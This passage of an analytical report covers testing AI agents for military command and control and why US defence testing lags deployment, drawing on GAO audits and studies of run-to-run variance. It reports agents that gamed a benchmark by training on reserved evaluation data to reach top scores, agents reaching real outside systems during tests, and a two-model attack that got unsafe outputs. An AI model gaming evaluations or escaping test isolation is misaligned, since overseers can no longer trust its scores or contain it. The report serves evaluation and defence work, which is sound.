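The invented warning unit does one small job in every encounter, so the railway can count encounters and check whether each alarm came in time. An AI agent's work has no equally obvious thing to count. Suppose the same railway buys an agent based on a language model for its control room, to handle reports of people near the track. The agent reads a report, works out the location, looks at trackside cameras, finds the trains heading that way, drafts a speed restriction and sends it to a signaller for approval. It chooses these steps itself, and a difficult report may take 20 of them.

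Even if the final draft is correct, the agent may have used yesterday's timetable, which happened to match today's, or messaged a driver directly, which it has no authority to do. A test that scores only the draft would pass both runs, so testers must record and judge the whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory. Each action also affects the next. If the agent opens the wrong camera, it bases its later actions on the wrong footage. Two similar reports can lead to very different trajectories, so testing the agent on one provides less evidence of how it will handle the other.

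Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, in which several agents work with human operators. A supplier's benchmark score for the language model is evidence only about the model.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reviewed how well existing test methods suit agents in military command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. They extracted 240 practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and examined what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them. The failures below come from their hypothetical scenarios.

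| Group | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class. | An agent reassigns a maintenance unit and a unit protecting the main force an hour before an attack. Testers treat both as routine reassignments and test only one. |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive. | An agent tracking ships chooses which sensors to query, so changing the test conditions also changes its inputs. |
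| Specifiability | The system's connections to other systems are fixed. | An ally's system joins the network, and the approved list of connections is immediately out of date. |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process. | Two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans. |
| Stability | Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change. | An agent hands its own guesses to the next watch as if they were observations. The software is unchanged, so nobody re-tests it. |
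| Stability | The objective stays the same. | An agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it had new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves. | Three agents write sound plans for supply, strikes and intelligence collection, but each plan assumes different positions for the forces. |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time. | An agent proposes changes faster than an officer can check them, and approval becomes a habit. |

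The review used public documents, which don't include everything test teams know, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of the test methods, without running experiments.

That inference is stronger for some assumptions than for others. If an agent chooses its own sources, testers cannot list all its inputs in advance, but they would have to measure how much its plans vary between identical runs.

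### A task with 20 steps

A tester might hope to avoid whole trajectories by testing each step separately and multiplying the results. If each of the invented agent's 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with this probability:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

An agent that is nearly perfect at each step therefore fails almost one task in five. With 100 steps, its success rate would be 37%.

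Even the 82% is unreliable, because the steps may not fail independently. If the failures all happen in the same runs, perhaps because the agent misread the report at the start, only 1% of tasks fail. If no two failures happen in the same run, 20% fail. The step results are therefore compatible with any task success rate from 80% to 99%.

The 99% success rate may not hold within the task either. Testers usually start each step from a correct state, but in a real run each step starts from whatever the earlier steps produced. If the last ten steps succeed only 95% of the time because the agent has collected a lot of irrelevant or slightly wrong information, the task succeeds about 54% of the time, still assuming independence. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, which raises the success rate. Testers can't calculate the combined effect of these errors and corrections from tests of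 single steps.

Testing the whole task also takes fewer runs. If the steps are independent, each must succeed about 99.95% of the time for the task to succeed 99% of the time. By the formula for runs without failures, showing this takes about 6,000 failure-free trials of each step, or 120,000 in total. For the whole task, 299 failure-free runs are enough to support the same 99% at 95% confidence, and their results reflect any dependence between the steps. The runs must be independent of one another and follow the operational profile, which is harder to arrange for agents than for the warning unit.

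### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks that involved fixing reported software faults. They ran each configuration ten times, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

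An average score doesn't show how an agent's successes are distributed across tasks. One agent in the study solved 63.5% of tasks on average. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve about 10% of them on all five attempts and over 99% at least once. Instead, it solved 49.1% every time and 76.2% at least once. So it solved about half the tasks reliably, about a quarter almost never, and the rest on some attempts but not others. An acceptance authority needs to know which of these groups its own tasks belong to.

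Other experiments from 2026 found similar patterns on different tasks:

- In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning problems from operations research, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. On the 34 hard tasks, the figures were 11 and 1.
- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. In a larger set, only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs passed every time. The average score hardly moved, because tasks that got better cancelled out tasks that got worse.
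- In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery in simulated worlds, two agents solved a problem again in 70% of later attempts if they had solved it the first time, and in 6% if they had not.

Repeated runs of one task resemble one another, like video frames from one train run, so the same design effect applies. *Unsatz* reports a correlation between runs of a task of 0.45 and 0.55 for the two leading agents, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports 0.78 for one agent. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for the invented control-room agent and the railway can do 300 runs. Running 30 reports ten times each gives about as much information on the average success rate as 55 independent runs, while running 150 reports twice each gives as much as 200. But only repeated runs show which reports the agent handles dependably, so the railway needs many different reports, plus extra runs of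 the few where a failure could kill someone.

Testers also have to decide which differences between runs matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome, of the path taken, and of cost and time. An agent may reach the same outcome by different paths, which makes auditing harder and can produce new kinds of failure. Differences in wording usually matter less. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) found that the answers from a company's document-search system varied in wording but kept much the same meaning. But the share of questions the system answered correctly at least once was substantially higher than the share it answered correctly on every run.

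Some of the variation comes from the environment, such as a slow database. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source by giving agents ten simulated tools that always respond the same way, so any remaining differences come from the model. The invented railway could do this first, then add realistic delays and missing data to learn whether the agent or its connections need work.

Comparing two agents can take more runs than a buyer expects. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The score was the probability that the program would give a late flight a higher predicted risk of delay than a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095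 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking them reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

None of these experiments involved military staff work or railways, and several tested only one or two agents. They are good evidence that a single run is a poor basis for accepting an agent, but their figures do not apply to other agents, so a buyer has to measure the variation between runs on its own tasks.

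### Variation from users

The experiments above kept the request fixed. In real use, one signaller might write "two kids by the bridge" and another might write a full paragraph with a map reference. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the many ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a system to their work. Benchmarks usually treat this variety as noise. The variety matters most for general-purpose models, because the developer cannot know what each buyer's staff will use them for.

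Schwartz and Waters divide evidence into three layers. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, local pilots show what happens in one setting, and long studies across many organisations show patterns that build up over time. Their example is a field study of generative AI at work, which found that employees took on wider jobs and that their work became more intense and fragmented. Benchmarks might have led managers to expect time savings instead.

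The proposed Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would collect the third kind of evidence. Large panels of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems in a "testing sandbox" and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the systems. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience that organisations could compare.

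A shared facility could save each buyer from building its own, but FRAME was still developing it when the proposal appeared, so its value is unproven. Because of its safeguards for participants, it studies high-stakes risks through substitute tasks, which, like the railway's dummies, may not be close enough to the real thing. Volunteers would also not behave like trained signallers. The invented railway can run a small version itself by asking 20 signallers to report the same incident in their own words and running the agent on each report.

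### Narrower claims that testers can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent-based system will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case could make instead:

- **Specifiability:** the agent has a limited role and context; testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even if the final answer looks acceptable; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
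- **Stability:** testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything the agent relies on in time.
- **Composability:** tests of the assembled system confirm or explain departures from tests of its parts; testers can observe what agents pass to one another; they can trace failures and the spread of errors; they can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly.

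There are no claims for supervisability because evidence for it requires trials with people, which the review did not cover. Many of the methods proposed for the other claims are recent and untested in command and control, but four kinds of evidence look achievable. The example of the invented control-room agent shows what each would involve.

The railway could limit the agent's mission by accepting it only for drafting speed restrictions on three named lines, from written reports by the railway's own staff. Testers can then sample reports of that kind. The idea comes from the operating conditions used for automated vehicles. It may work less well in war, where an adversary tries to create situations outside those limits.

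The railway can judge whether an agent's steps were correct by writing rules about its recorded actions, such as "the agent reads today's timetable before drafting a restriction" and "the agent never contacts a driver". A program can check every run against these rules, however the agent words its answer.

The flight-delay experiment shows the risk of judging AI agents only by their scores. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a buyer who picked the top result would have chosen a program that broke the rules. The best score was 0.8293 with those runs and 0.7695 without them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these cases by tracing how data moved through every delivered program and reading each suspicious result. Human review was still necessary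 because the automatic search also flagged seven programs that they cleared.

Testers cannot use rules to decide whether the agent chose a sensible camera. They increasingly ask another language model to judge such questions, but this judge also needs testing. Richard and colleagues cite research in which no automated judge did well on every type of task, and rewording the marking instructions without altering their meaning changed the verdicts. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The review recommends using such judges to explore and sort results rather than for certification.

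**Executable limits.** A checker placed between the agent and its tools can block any message addressed to a driver. Like the run-time monitors described earlier, the checker enforces this limit even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. But it must cover every tool that could send a message, and it can't enforce an instruction as vague as "avoid unnecessary delays".

**Measured variation between runs.** The railway first repeats a fixed set of reports, starting each run with the same software and memory, to measure how much the agent normally varies. Because the agent's memory grows in service, the railway also keeps a frozen copy of the accepted version and sends a sample of live reports to both the agent in service and the frozen copy. If their outputs differ more than the outputs of two frozen copies do, the agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour, and the acceptance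 evidence may no longer be valid. Testers can look for the cause by altering parts of the memory while keeping everything else the same.

Systems of several agents need their own tests. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Testers can also insert known errors into the messages between agents and record whether the next agent corrects them or passes them on. If the railway adds a second agent to plan replacement buses, it should test the two together, since testing each separately would not show how they work together.

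### Isolating the test environment

A test plan for agents must also include isolating the test environment, because an agent with working tools can send a real message or change a real record during a test, while an image classifier can only give a wrong answer. Agents under test reached real outside systems in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face breach mentioned in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

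The flight-delay experiment used a simple form of isolation. Each run had its own container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with no network connection except to the language model. The final scoring data stayed out of the agents' reach, which also protected the result.

The invented railway could give its agent copies of the timetable and message system, with test accounts that have no access to real trains. Before the first run, a security team should try to get out of the test environment using only the agent's tools. The plan should name someone who can stop every run at once. Testers should log each attempt by the agent to reach an outside system and treat it as a test result even if a barrier blocked it, because the real control room may not have the same barrier.

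Isolation makes the tests less realistic, since a copied message system lacks the impatient signallers and unexpected data of the live one. After the isolated tests, the railway could let the agent read live reports without sending messages, and compare its drafts with what the signallers did. This stage still needs care, because search requests and database queries send information out.

### Agent Network and other live programmes

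Armed forces are already buying agents while these methods are still being developed. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced one such programme on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, and delivery on "aggressive timelines". The department's AI test manual excludes generative AI, so it has no ready-made test requirements for agents built on language models.

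The promise that the agents will not strike targets is probably the easiest to support. If they have no tool that can issue a strike order, testers can inspect the list of tools and try to make the agents act outside it. Showing that the options are sound is much harder, because the agents search changing data and nobody can list their inputs beforehand. Testers could replay recorded intelligence many times and measure how often the recommended option changes, or how often the agents overlook a report that experts consider decisive.

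The department also says that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This claim concerns supervisability, the group for which the review derives no claims. A commander may choose freely among three options without knowing that an agent discarded a better fourth. Trials with planted errors, like those proposed for train drivers, could measure how often commanders reject a bad option and whether they still do so under time pressure.

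The programme's scope will probably grow. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the programme will begin with military decision-making and predictive targeting, and more broadly aims to offer agents to many units through a common network. Each added agent or data source changes the combined system, so the acceptance authority would need a rule for when to repeat the system-level tests. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office in charge became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but that existing programmes continue.

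US Army Cyber Command describes a more gradual approach in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Its commander says that staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and that humans currently check all the agents' work. The command monitors the agents, retrains them as needed and gives them more autonomy as they prove capable.

The human checks could provide useful evidence for each increase in autonomy if the command records the results separately for every retrained version.

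## Why testing lags deployment, from audits and policy records

Checking every retrained version of an agent takes people and time, and the US defence department has recently had less of both for testing. The department's testing record is unusually easy to follow because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published its findings.

### The January 2026 strategy

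The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be usable within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this ability a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum does not require any particular model to be fielded by day 30. But the office must report monthly on the "deployment velocity" of seven priority projects, so officials have a strong reason to treat the 30 days as a deadline.

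The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, security authorisation, contracting and hiring. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. The law still protects independent operational testing of major weapons programmes. But DoD Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive its requirements for reserved test data or access to the developer's models.

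The statutory protection may cover little of the department's AI. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force had not yet acquired a modern AI capability through the standard process for major programmes. Its AI projects were research efforts, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems.

The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also writes the policy for developmental testing. Since August 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees responsible use of AI, has reported to the same official. Under this arrangement, one official can settle disputes quickly, but there isn't the separation that the law gives operational testing.

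### Delay as an operational risk

The strategy presents military AI as a race in which commercial models improve so quickly that forces with models months or years old will fall behind. The Department of War therefore considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports a speech in which Hegseth said that barriers, including test and evaluation, "are now treated as operational risks".

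The strategy also calls for operators to find out whether the department's systems work by trying them in the field. Developers will get feedback within days, and money will go to the projects with the best figures for use and effect on the mission. Experience in service would thus replace some of the testing before release, but errors that nobody notices would go unrecorded.

Delay does have a cost, as the invented railway can show. Suppose its unaided drivers fail to stop in time for 20 of 200 people a year, and a good warning unit would halve that number. Six more months of testing would then cost 5 people the protection they could have had. If the unit instead made drivers careless and doubled the failures to 40 a year, six months of use would add 10. With a probability p that the unit is harmful, immediate release is the better choice if:

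5 × (1 − p) > 10 × p

This holds when p is below one third. The railway needs some evidence to judge whether p is that low, and early tests are the obvious source. The strategy makes the same comparison for every model and use at once, without estimating either risk.

A War on the Rocks article calls the strategy's removal of many barriers long overdue, but argues that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". A security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and a new engineer may wait most of a year for a clearance. The article also argues that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators stop using systems when nobody has established how they fail. It reports that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. This suggests that waivers alone did not speed up the work, although the delay may have had unrelated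 causes.

Letting officials waive a test requirement case by case also raises a legal objection, because the requirement is then no longer a minimum but negotiable. The result depends on whether the officials handling each waiver have the time and knowledge to judge it. The strategy gives them more to judge by requiring contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which leaves the government to manage risks that a supplier's own restrictions might have reduced. It also made "model objectivity" a primary buying criterion before the department had benchmarks for it.

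A short deadline also weakens the claim that testing can support. If the invented railway can stage 40 encounters a day, it needs 75 days to stage all 2,995. In 30 days it can stage 1,200, and a run without misses would support a limit of only 1 in 400. An acceptance authority could reasonably approve the unit on that basis if the approval stated the weaker limit.

### Cuts at the operational test office

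In May 2025, eight months before the strategy, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. According to Military Times (2026), his memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results between January and June 2026. The auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, reviewed documents, and interviewed officials. Their figures for authorised civilian posts are below, with totals added.

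| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times reports the same totals of 30 and 45 but gives 126 authorised posts before the order, rather than 89. The two starting figures are hard to reconcile. The initial cut was 66% if there were 89 posts, or 76% if there were 126.

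The table counts authorised posts, so it does not show how many people were overseeing tests on a given date. A post can be vacant, and someone whose post has been cut may still be working out a notice period. The office issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025, and a temporary funding law halted the process in November. The figures also exclude military staff and contractors. Hegseth ordered contractor support to end within seven days.

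The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell by 92, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Military Times reports that some of the 92 had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Therefore, not all 92 lost scrutiny they needed.

Even with the shorter list, each post has more to cover. The number of programmes per post rose from 2.1 (265 programmes and 126 posts), or 3.0 using the lower starting figure of 89 posts, to 3.8 (173 programmes and 45 posts). These ratios are crude because some posts are administrative, but they are consistent with accounts from the office's action officers, who follow individual programmes. The officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support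 contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

Coverage is lowest for the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on this route, or about 14%, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, and action officers worried that the armed services could choose it to avoid operational and live-fire testing. We cannot tell how much of the gap came from the staff cuts, because the count of 15 is for a single date.

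GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not report a confirmed case of this, but an audit soon after the cuts was unlikely to settle the question, because a fault that testers missed may take years to appear. Much of the evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in the office's size but also know its workload best. The audit also does not separate weapons that use AI from other weapons.

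### Unfilled posts for responsible AI

A second office, the Responsible AI Division, deals more directly with AI. It is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office and is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the department had carried out its 2022 plan for responsible AI, which contains 64 tasks.

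According to audit figures in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

A council that brings together the department's organisations to solve problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those organisations told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap. The council stopped meeting more than a year before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gap.

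GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects, out of the 378 AI uses the department had reported. According to KJZZ, six officials had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

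The department agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the audit.

### Where the lag comes from

The Air Force was already behind on AI testing when the National Academies finished their study, before the 2025 cuts and the 2026 strategy, which may have widened the lag. It had no service-wide group of AI testing experts, and each project devised its own tests. The committee called earlier testing in general "notoriously under-resourced".

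Incentives partly explain why testing lags deployment. The strategy has officials rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, but it has no comparable measure of whether testing was adequate. An official who approves a system early improves this month's figures, while a fault may appear only after that official has left the post.

Testers also get blamed for delays they did not cause. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that programmes often attribute delays to problems found in testing. In GAO's view, many of those programmes had started with unrealistic plans, which testing exposed. In a 2025 review, major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in a 2019 review. Removing tests from such a programme would leave its faults undetected and its plan unrealistic.

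Staff shortages go beyond the two offices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Without knowing how many AI specialists it has, the department cannot work out how many more its testers need. Almost three years later, according to Military Times, GAO was still asking Congress to make the department assign responsibility and a timetable for this task. Test organisations also told GAO that they struggle to match private-sector pay.

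Some testers lack access to what they need to test. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods from machine learning research are inadequate for defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and a separate government organisation tests it. That separation makes results more credible, but it also means that the testers do not control the training data or the model. Contracts can give testers access, but War on the Rocks reports that the department often fails to secure rights even to data from its own operations. The department relies on vendors' benchmarks for evaluation.

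Because testing lags deployment, outsiders have no independent figures for checking the current accuracy of Maven, a system that identifies objects in images and video. The most recent public figures that War on the Rocks could find are from 2024. In evaluations by an Army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. US forces have since used Maven, together with a commercial language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. The 60% measures object recognition, so it does not mean that 400 of those targets were wrong, and Maven may have improved greatly since 2024.

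Testers who join late are less likely to get access. GAO's 2025 audit compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product, and seek user feedback throughout. The auditors visited three test organisations and read the plans of eight weapons programmes. Policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices, but policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, largely did not. The auditors found no evidence that any of the eight programmes had put the practices into effect.

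For example, staff at an Air Force test centre told GAO that testers historically did not usually share their findings with a programme until the final report was signed, so developers learned of faults later than they needed to. But the audit mainly compares documents and does not measure how much faster or safer a programme becomes when testers join early.

Test methods for AI are also immature, and more staff and better contracts would not fix that. The Air Force built its test infrastructure for physical weapons, according to Federal News Network's report on the National Academies study. The committee thought that most AI projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial practice, but methods invented for one project are inconsistent and do not scale to many. The 30-day rule makes this worse because it applies to the newest general-purpose models. These are generative, so they fall outside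 DoD Manual 5000.101, and the department has no specific test requirements for the systems with which it plans to move fastest.

Even a well-equipped team needs to know what result would be good enough. The National Academies describe a "fundamental and persistent challenge" in understanding which requirements to test AI systems against. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for such requirements in the department's policies for buying software. They imagined two programs, one that uses AI to recommend targets and one that plans flights with conventional software, and worked through the planning documents each would have to write. At each step they judged whether policy gave explicit, partial or no guidance.

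The policies worked reasonably well for building software in stages and for general cybersecurity. They covered training data, model tracing, when to retrain, and how to manage drift poorly or not at all. For the targeting program, for example, they covered how to protect data and negotiate rights to it but set no requirement for label quality, so a program office could follow every instruction and still have no agreed standard for the images it tests on. Because the conventional program went through the same steps, Lugo and Davis could separate gaps specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software.

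They studied documents and hypothetical cases, and assigned the ratings by judgement. Their list of the main policies also leaves out DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers some of these subjects, so the real gaps may be somewhat smaller than they found. However, the manual would not specify what score the program office should require.

These causes reinforce one another. A tester who joins after the contract is signed cannot ask for access to the training data, and so cannot tell whether the test images resemble it. Restoring the operational test office to its former size would not provide the missing criteria for language models, and better criteria would achieve little if only three people were available to spread them across 378 uses of AI.

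### Remedies and their status

The table lists the main proposals, the cause each addresses, and how far it has got.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy | Late involvement | All open in March 2026; most target dates fall between the end of 2026 and January 2028 |
| Assessment framework under section 1533 of the 2026 defence act | Unclear criteria | In law; its effect depends on the standards the department writes |
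| Standard testing methods under a presidential memorandum | Immature methods, dependence on vendors | Ordered in June 2026; no dedicated funding, according to War on the Rocks |
| Staff for the Responsible AI Division and a charter for its council | Staff, coordination | Agreed; not done by 22 October 2026 |
| Explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programmes | Incentive to avoid testing | A question GAO raised for Congress in June 2026 |

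The shift to earlier testing has the clearest timetable. According to GAO, the department and its services fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five, and rejected one. The Navy declined to require user agreements in its test plans and offered instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to planning teams. The department and the Air Force aim to finish their revisions by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. Models that change every few months will go through many versions before then.

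A separate memorandum from November 2025 orders the department to modernise its test facilities but also to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the memorandum's effect. Earlier testing is compatible with lighter oversight if testers join at the start and find faults sooner. If programmes adopt only the lighter oversight, they will have less testing both early and late in development.

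Section 1533 provides for a framework for assessing AI models across the department. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to create the framework, because that duty is set by statute. The board might still waive the framework's requirements for a particular programme if the department issues them only as policy. The framework would help most if each programme had to state its required performance and conditions of use before testing. Without those statements, a common checklist would make reports look alike, but the acceptance authority would still have to guess what score is good enough.

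Shared evaluation tools could save each programme from inventing its own tests and reduce dependence on vendors' benchmarks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. War on the Rocks welcomes both but points out that the memorandum puts no office in charge of assurance and provides no money for it. The memorandum also requires the department to deploy new models within a month, so programmes will need the shared tools before they are ready.

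Shared tests also become less reliable with reuse. In May 2026 the department increased the number of suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each supplier submits a new model every three months, a common test set would be used 32 times a year. This reuse would inflate the best scores, as in the earlier example of the supplier with 20 versions of its detector. The department would need a steady supply of new test cases and people to write them, and it would still have to test each complete system.

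Test data also need permanent storage. The operational test office relies on a contractor-managed repository, so a contract stoppage could interrupt its access. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own repository. This would let testers compare a new version of a system with older ones, provided the records identify which version produced each result.

### The same lag in hospitals

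The problem does not seem peculiar to defence, because testing also lagged deployment in civilian hospitals, which had no enemy to outpace and no Barrier Removal Board. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis model described earlier before the University of Michigan's study showed how many cases it missed.

Some of the causes look familiar. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect how it worked, although Michigan could compare its scores with patients' records. The model's measured performance also depended on which scores counted as early enough to help a doctor.

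Hospitals have different incentives. A hospital that validates a model pays for the whole study, while every other hospital can read the result. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to do it, even if all would benefit from an early study. Small hospitals probably also lack the specialists to run one. Shared evaluation could help for the same reason as in defence, although hospitals would still need local checks because their patients differ.

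A newer version of the software existed by the time the main result of the Swedish breast screening trial was published, even though the trial shows no sign of the pressures in the defence record. Part of the delay came from waiting for cancers to appear between screenings, and extra staff could not have shortened that wait.

The two medical examples show that testing can lag deployment without wartime pressure, and that some of the lag comes from how long harm takes to become visible. They are too few to show how common the lag is. National Academies experts told Federal News Network that federal agencies in general have the same difficulty assessing AI, but they were giving an opinion, not a measured rate.

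The FDA also has to deal with frequent updates, but it uses the change control plans described earlier instead of waivers. Under these plans, the agency and the manufacturer agree on the tests and pass criteria before the new version exists. A defence programme could similarly have reserved data, criteria and trained operators ready before a supplier releases its next model. The test team could then spend the 30 days running tests instead of designing them, though the department would have to pay the team between releases.
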